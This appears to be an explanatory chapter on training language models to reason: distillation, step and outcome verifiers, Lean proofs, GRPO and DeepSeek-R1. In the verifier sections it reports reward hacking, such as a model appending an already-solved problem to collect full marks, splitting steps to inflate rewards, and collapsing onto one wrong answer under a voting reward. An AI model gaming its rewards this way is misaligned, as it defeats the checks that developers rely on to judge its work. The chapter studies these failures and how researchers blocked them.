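The models had different starting points, so the table does not isolate the effect of the datasets. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already scored 47.4% on the 2025 AIME and 62.5% on GPQA Diamond. Fine-tuning added 36 points in mathematics but only 6 in science, where stored knowledge probably matters more.

Yan and colleagues' smaller experiments show the effect of the data more clearly, because each comparison uses the same student and teacher. Trained on 50,000 mathematics solutions sampled at a low temperature, the student scored 71.9% on the 2025 AIME. With the same number sampled at a higher temperature, which made them more varied, it scored 76.1%, and with twice as many of these varied solutions it scored 78.9%. Training on 50,000 low-temperature solutions and then 50,000 high-temperature ones raised the score to 81.3%.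 The student apparently learned more from varied solutions once it had mastered the teacher's most typical ones.

They also examined which sentences the student had learned from its teacher. Sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the untrained student did were more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Choosing training solutions rich in such sentences raised the score from 76.1% to 79.2% without adding examples. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than reinforce what the student already tends to write, although a low-probability sentence is not necessarily beyond the student's ability.

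### Limits of imitation

Repeated training on the same solutions makes a model's attempts less varied. The loss is lowest when the model gives the training solution a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for other correct solutions. If two methods each start with a probability of 0.3 and training raises one to 0.95, the other can have at most 0.05. Cobbe and colleagues saw this on test problems when they trained a model for 100 passes through GSM8K. Its single-attempt score kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply.

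The best point to stop fine-tuning therefore depends on what training comes next. Yan and colleagues trained for six passes and saw improvement throughout. But Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier checkpoints made better starting points for reinforcement learning, which depends on finding correct solutions by sampling.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to imitate the style of reasoning without reasoning correctly. Copying a phrase such as "let me check that" lowers the loss whether or not a real check follows. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' training set to be correct, yet training on the set produced a strong model. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which scrambling the structure of solutions hurt performance more than corrupting their content. But when Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures, more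 solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and training on them made the models worse. On addition, the written steps became nonsense.

Copying correct solutions also gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Yan and colleagues had a fine-tuned student solve 50,000 of its training problems again, limiting each attempt to 1.5 times the length of the teacher's solution. The student reached the limit on 15,000 of them. They had the teacher rewrite the later parts of these attempts and trained the student on the rewritten versions, which raised its score on each test by less than a point. Narrow fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other abilities.

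Finally, the source of the solutions limits what the student can learn. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek's student scored 72.6% and its teacher 79.8%, while Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 56.7% and its teacher 60.0%. A better teacher does not always help. Yu and colleagues report that weak students may struggle with long solutions and learn more from shorter ones or from a smaller teacher.

A student model can exceed its teacher's average score. If a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the student trains on better solutions than the teacher usually writes. But a problem the teacher never solves contributes no correct solutions. Self-training has the same difficulty, and Zelikman and colleagues could not get it started with GPT-2, even on addition. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger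 base models and more reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model outscored its teacher on GSM8K, 81.5% to 77.4%, but only after they trained a second model to choose the best of 48 attempts.

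## Training trials: verifiers for answers, steps and proofs

The second model in that experiment was a verifier, which scores proposed solutions. A verifier can choose among several attempts when a model answers a question, or supply the reward for reinforcement learning during training. In 2021, using a trained verifier to choose among attempts raised a small model's score about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But most verifiers accept some flawed solutions, and a model trained on a verifier's rewards can learn to produce those solutions.

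### Why checking can be easier than solving

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Many mathematics problems are likewise easier to check than to solve. Checking is even easier in training, because developers use problems with known answers and a program only has to compare two numbers.

When the correct answer is unknown, the verifier has to judge the solution's steps. This can be easier than writing a solution, because the verifier only has to recognise which steps are sound. But if a solution states without explanation that there are 1,430 ways to arrange some objects, checking it may mean counting the arrangements again.

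### Choosing among attempts

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier for GSM8K in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes through the training problems. Further passes would have made its attempts less varied.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if it reaches the right final answer.
3. Train a second model for one pass through the labelled solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

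The 7,500 or so training problems thus yielded about 750,000 labelled solutions. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. However, writing 100 solutions with the smaller model takes more computation than writing one with the larger model.

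With few training problems, the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than the reverse, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often rely on rough cues. Liu and colleagues found the opposite with smaller models. Enlarging their verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while enlarging the generator by the same amount raised it by 5.1. Even their best verifier missed many correct solutions. When the generator made 32 attempts at each problem, at least one was right on 94% of problems, but the verifier picked a correct answer on only 81.5%, even with 48 attempts to choose from.

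In Cobbe and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the number of attempts up to about 400 per problem and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Suppose that 20% of attempts are correct and that one in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every correct one. The system then submits a correct solution 97% of the time with 20 attempts, 90% with 100 and 67% with 400. Taking the most common answer among several top-ranked solutions reduces this risk. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

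### Grading answers or grading steps

Labelling solutions by their final answers rewards some bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and gave the right answer, 12.

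To measure how common such solutions were, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. Outcome supervision used only the final answers, so the model trained on its own attempts that reached the correct answer, as in STaR. Process supervision used the steps. For this, the researchers either fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions or trained a verifier on 1,560 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first major mistake.

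The table gives the percentage of problems with wrong final answers and, among solutions with right answers, the percentage with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Method of choosing from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own attempts with right answers | Outcome verifier | 16.6 | 12.4 |
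| Human-written solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Process verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human-written solutions, then own attempts that the outcome verifier ranked highest | Outcome verifier | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Training on final answers produced about as many right answers as training on human solutions and needed far less labelling, but it also produced more flawed reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough. Each is based on 200 solutions, and the 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error, or rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

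The outcome verifier worked nearly as well as the process verifier, although it was trained only on final answers. Its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than computing the answer. They caution that the result may not hold in other fields, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

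*Let's Verify Step by Step* used 800,000 human labels of solution steps and found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, whose problems are harder than GSM8K's. With 1,860 attempts per problem, the process verifier selected a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. The difference in difficulty may partly explain the contrast with GSM8K, since right answers with flawed reasoning are more common on hard problems.

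### Labelling steps automatically

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. They usually have a model continue a solution several times from each step, and they label the step correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and found the labels noisy.

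The method measures how likely the model is to reach the correct answer from a given step, so it can mislabel the step itself. If a model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time, and the step is labeled correct. If a correct step in a hard problem leads to the answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled wrong.

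The researchers compared verifiers on ProcessBench, a test in which a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average F1 on four problem sets |
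|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Labels from continuations worked best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the filtered data scored 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the researchers prompted to check the steps, scored 87.9. Skill at solving problems may therefore matter more to a verifier than special training.

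Best-of-n tests did not show these differences. Choosing from eight attempts at each problem, the verifier trained on continuations averaged 65.9% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, while majority voting averaged 66.2%. These tests score only the final answer, so a verifier gains nothing by rejecting a flawed solution whose answer is right. Every open verifier that Zhang and colleagues tested, apart from their own, found the error in fewer than half of such solutions on average. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy on both answers and steps, because the two measure different abilities.

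Newer labelling methods reduce the noise. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps higher when they move the model towards the known answer. Its verifier scored 21.87% higher overall on PRMBench, another test of error detection, than one trained on labels from continuations.

### Written critiques and how models exploit them

Most of these verifiers output only a score for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) defines a generative verifier as one that writes a critique before judging the step.

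In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such verifiers without known answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checked each solution 16 times, and the researchers labelled each step correct or incorrect by majority vote. On 75 solutions that they annotated themselves, these labels matched their own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. When they gave the checking model the right answer instead of using votes, the resulting verifiers were slightly worse, because the model tended to approve flawed steps in any solution that reached that answer.

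The verifiers then provided the rewards for reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 34.5% on six mathematics tests. Training with the critique-writing verifier raised the average to 47.4%. A verifier that judged steps without a critique raised it to 44.1%, and rewards based on matching answers raised it to 43.9%. The critique-writing verifier provided better rewards than the other verifier even though it scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5.

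The advantage over answer matching held on all six tests, but on each of the two AIME exams it was one question out of 30. The verifier was also trained on a larger model's judgements, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

These results depended on preventing the model from earning reward without solving the problem. In early runs, it learned to append to its response an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer with nothing after it.

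Rewarding individual steps created another loophole. One version of the reward was

r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k of the n steps pass and y is 1 if the verifier accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with one bad step out of four earns 0.30. Splitting the good steps until there are 20 in total raises this to 0.38 without improving the mathematics, and the model learned to do so. Under a different formula, it wrote whole solutions as a single step. Using only the final verdict avoided both problems.

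Majority voting also failed as a direct reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement among 16 attempts, performance collapsed after 150 training steps because the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes the wider problem to imperfect training labels, which give step verifiers systematic errors that a model can exploit.

### Matching answers by rule

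*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that learned step verifiers are opaque and open to gaming, two problems that rule-based rewards had removed. Persuasive writing cannot affect a rule that checks only the final answer. An exact text match is enough for GSM8K, where every answer is an integer. Other problems need rules for equivalent forms, since a text match would reject 1/2 when the reference is 0.5. Such an error penalises correct reasoning and trains the model to prefer one notation.

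Checking only the final answer lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the MATH dataset, which asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. After reinforcement learning, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5, and also got 4.5.

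Their main question was whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. To measure its causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and calculated

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after k of the T reasoning tokens, and JS measures how far pₖ is from the probability after all T. A value near zero means the model's answer was already fixed before the reasoning began. A second measure, sufficiency, is the share of cases in which another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning with the question.

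The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and symbol manipulation. Training generally raised accuracy, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about 5 points better than one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did 18 points better. In one extreme case, a Llama model working on a number puzzle wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt, as its reasoning.

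On the hardest MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Outcome rewards therefore seem more likely to produce useful reasoning when a problem requires it. But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, and the faulty triangle came from this experiment.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, using eight tasks where both measures had been near zero. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With larger sets of examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

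The other remedy added one of the two measures to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. It did not guarantee sensible reasoning, however. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with the causal-importance reward wrote two long lists of unexplained numbers before its answer.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant can check a proof without a known answer, which answer matching requires. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives the example of proving A → (B → A), which means that if A is true, then B implies A. In Lean, the command "intro a" assumes A and leaves B → A to prove. Then "intro b" assumes B and leaves A to prove, and "exact a" completes the proof by citing the first assumption. Writing "exact b" instead produces an error, because b proves B, not A.

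This makes repeated attempts much more useful, because Lean can identify a valid proof even if only one attempt in 1,000 produces one.

Google DeepMind used Lean's proof checks as the training reward for AlphaProof, announced in 2024. A language model first translated problems from ordinary language into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, Lean checked the results, and the system trained on those that passed. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, because the altered statement might also have a proof or disproof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

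Open provers improved quickly with similar training. Goedel-Prover proved 57.6% of the miniF2F test statements within 32 attempts in early 2025. Its larger successor, Goedel-Prover-V2, reached 88.1% later that year, and 90.4% when it could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages.

Lean's reward has a drawback too, because a proof with one gap gets the same zero as nonsense. Developers can, however, split a theorem into smaller lemmas and reward the model for proving each one.

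Mistranslated statements are another risk. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translation that doesn't account for this can turn a false claim into a true one. Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. Lean also accepts unfinished proofs that contain the placeholder "sorry", with only a warning, so a training system has to reject them.

Formal tools can also help train verifiers for ordinary text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes recent work that uses formal tools instead of human annotators to label steps.

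### Graders for written proofs

Most proofs are written in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean is laborious. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek instead trained a language model to grade written proofs. Human experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score experts would give it.

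A grader rewarded only for its score could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it listed faults that did not exist. DeepSeek added a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real, which raised the average quality rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96. The first grader then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model, which also had to assess its own proofs and earned more for accurate assessments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that testing such a model with the grader that trained it, or a closely related one, would be circular.

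Errors matter more when one result builds on another. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes systems in which false lemmas accumulate and ruin the run because the verifier is too weak. It proposes a deliberately one-sided grader that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs it rejects below a small limit:

maximise P(reject | invalid), subject to P(reject | valid) ≤ τ

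Suppose a system proposes 1,000 lemmas with proofs, of which 100 proofs are valid, and the grader rejects 10% of the valid ones. If it also rejects 95% of the invalid ones, it accepts 90 valid proofs and 45 invalid ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are invalid. If it rejects 99% of the invalid ones, it accepts only 9 of them, and one in 11 accepted proofs is invalid.

A developer can make a grader stricter by running it several times and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error. If each run catches 60% of flawed proofs independently, five runs catch 99%. But if each run also rejects 5% of valid proofs, five runs reject 23% of them. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain is smaller than in this calculation.

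## Training trials: reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the known one, whereas grading a written proof takes judgement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses checks like this to train a model on its own attempts. In the best-known trial, DeepSeek raised a base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. That base model had already learned from a lot of mathematical text, and DeepSeek's first attempts with smaller models had failed.

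### The training loop

Each round of RLVR starts with a batch of problems. The model makes several attempts at each, a program checks the answers, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The next round uses the updated model.

Fine-tuning usually goes through its examples once or twice, but Lambert notes that RLVR can return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes new attempts each time, so it does not keep copying the same solution.

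In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, generated either by the starting model or by the latest version. The two methods gave similar results early in training, but using the latest version's solutions gave a clear advantage later, once the model had changed. GRPO, which also makes bad attempts less likely, did better than both.

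### How GRPO scores attempts

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in the same paper. For a problem q, the model writes a group of G attempts, o₁, …, o_G, which earn rewards r₁, …, r_G. The algorithm gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore gives three times as much weight to making each correct attempt more likely as to making each wrong one less likely.

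The full objective, in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) · Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D_KL ) ]

where ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ|q) / π_old(oᵢ|q)

E is the average over problems and groups of attempts. π_old is the version of the model that wrote the attempts, and π_θ is the version being trained. The ratio ρᵢ therefore starts at 1 and rises as attempt i becomes more probable. ε sets the clipping range, and β sets how strongly training penalizes differences from a reference model, which is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

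Clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. With ε = 0.2, an attempt adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more probable if correct, or 20% less probable if wrong. If an update moves an attempt's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake.

The right value of ε depends on the run. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low value cuts off the training signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for the model's first reinforcement learning stage, so a correct attempt could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect.

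The drift penalty compares the updated model with the reference model, π_ref:

D_KL = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

The penalty is zero when the updated model and the reference model give an attempt the same probability. If the updated model gives it half the reference probability, the penalty is 2 − log 2 − 1 = 0.31. DeepSeek multiplied this penalty by a β of only 0.001. It also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Huang and colleagues later analysed similar resets in theory.

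GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Such predictions are difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by using the group's average reward as the baseline. In a DeepSeek test on MATH, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning.

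### Choosing problems

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This is partly why the generated problems in Zhang and colleagues' work were most useful when the model solved them only some of the time.

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, deals with this by keeping only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. It also drops the drift penalty and sets separate upper and lower clipping limits. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used DAPO for its mathematics training.

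Larger groups help with hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, but only a 53% chance that 64 will. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when eight of the 16 succeed.

### Early trials and OpenAI's o1

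Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a large corpus of mathematical web pages and then on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 attempts at each and up to 1,024 tokens per attempt. The rewards came from a trained model rather than a direct answer check, so this was not yet pure RLVR.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The base model had scored 36.2% on MATH with few-shot prompting, so fine-tuning on worked solutions had added about twice as many points as reinforcement learning.

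OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that much larger gains were possible. Lambert counts it and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 9.3% and 49.9%. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so how much reinforcement learning contributed is unclear from these scores.

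### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's trial is easier to interpret because its developers described the method and released the model. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They applied GRPO without any fine-tuning first and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then give its answer, with a pair of tags around each part, but gave no guidance on how to reason. A correct answer and use of the tags counted equally toward the reward. The reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics problems, as well as programming, science and logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

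In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting pre-training.

The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the later version of the paper in *Nature*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes 71.0% from the original preprint. On MATH, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level and quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels.

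R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. The table gives percentage scores for models that were all trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

| Model | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | MATH subset | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | General fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 |
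| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of edited solutions | 59.0 | 94.2 | 66.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | R1-Dev1 with reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| R1 | R1-Dev3 with further reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

R1-Zero scored almost twice as high on the AIME as DeepSeek-V3, which had more conventional post-training. But R1-Dev3 matched R1-Zero on the AIME through fine-tuning alone. Its training set included about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek generated with a model trained with reinforcement learning and then filtered for correctness. The base model could therefore learn almost as well by imitating solutions, but reinforcement learning first had to train a model that could produce them.

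### Longer responses and more checking

R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Longer reasoning became more common because it led to the right answer more often, as in the parity experiments. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

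The way the training objective averages over tokens can also affect the length of a model's attempts. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token attempt. This can make wrong attempts longer. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group of attempts, which removes the difference in penalty.

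The finished DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 2024 competition problems, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, using an average of 711 tokens. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers took more tokens in total than one DeepSeek-R1 response but barely improved GPT-4o's score. Separate attempts cannot build on one another or correct earlier mistakes, which may partly explain the gap, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

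Responses also contained more signs of checking. Three experts listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

In one response, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote that it had found "an aha moment", went back to the original equation and squared both sides again.

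Word counts are weak evidence of better checking. They can rise simply because responses get longer, and the list included ordinary words such as "but" and "however". The late surge in "wait" also roughly coincided with the increase in the length limit. A model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step, as the model did in that example.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning created this behaviour or only made it more common. DeepSeek says it emerged without explicit teaching. However, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models and a significant volume of reasoning traces, so the base model had probably seen solutions that included self-checking. Olmo 3's mid-training data also included reasoning traces, and supplying two tokens was enough to make the model produce much better solutions without reinforcement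 learning.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning could improve a model that had not seen o1's reasoning. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gain cannot have come from imitating o1's reasoning. But the model could still have learned from corrections in solutions written by people or older models, and accuracy scores do not show how often it checked its work.

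Reinforcement learning most likely strengthened habits that pre-training had already introduced, at least in DeepSeek-V3-Base. The style of the final DeepSeek-R1 is even weaker evidence of spontaneous behaviour, because annotators and another model rewrote its first fine-tuning examples to sound more conversational.

### Why the method worked from about 2024

Researchers had trained models on correct answers since at least 2022, when Zelikman and colleagues published STaR. Lambert lists several later efforts, including VinePPO, which rewarded correct answers to GSM8K and MATH problems, and Tülu 3, which introduced the term RLVR. He writes that the earlier methods either did not scale as far as DeepSeek-R1's or improved mathematics and programming but weakened other abilities. He also cites several sources suggesting that this kind of training became viable only with leading models from about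 2024.

Stronger base models are the best-supported explanation. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. They tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large model, but in its own tests the method worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was no bigger than one of the models on which it failed. Qwen's developers had specialised that model in mathematics, so better pre-training data can evidently make up for some lack of size, presumably by making correct attempts common enough to reinforce.

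Rewards that were harder to exploit also helped. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long runs. It saw this while training DeepSeek-R1 with a reward model for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising but performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had also tried process rewards and a search method modelled on game-playing programs, but could not get either to work well at scale.

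More stable algorithms made long runs practical, but GRPO was probably not essential, since well-tuned PPO nearly matched it. The ability to handle long responses may have mattered more, because reinforcement learning improves accuracy partly by lengthening the model's reasoning. DeepSeekMath limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for this, while R1-Zero eventually allowed 65,536.

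### Returns to more computing

Pre-training loss tends to follow a power law, falling by a smaller and smaller amount with each doubling of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve describes reinforcement learning better:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

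For example, suppose a run starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 processor-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, so the first tripling of compute adds 10 points and the second adds 6. A change to the training method can raise the ceiling or help the model approach it sooner, and a short run may not show which of these it does.

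*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that the study used more than 400,000 processor-hours, and that a larger model needed a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match an 8-billion-parameter one.

The curves predict performance on 1,000 held-out problems similar to the training problems, so they do not predict scores on harder or different tests. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such predictions were more reliable for some training data and test subjects than for others. They also showed mathematically that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same training process over a limited range. This may explain why Shen and colleagues could fit a straight line to their chess models' scores, which were still rising steadily.

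### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can make a model rely on fewer methods. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from six tests, both before and after training, and used a language model to group the responses by method. An algebraic solution and an exhaustive search counted as different methods, but solutions that differed only in notation or arithmetic did not.

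The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). It fell on all six tests, and most on programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. On one programming question, the base model used three methods in 16 responses, while the trained model used the same method every time.

In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Many of these methods may have been rare rather than new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time.

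Cheng and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that first chooses a method and then carries it out. Suppose it chooses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% before training, and only A and B work. With a very weak drift penalty, training removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. Without any penalty, the model ends up using only A, because the most common working method gains probability fastest.

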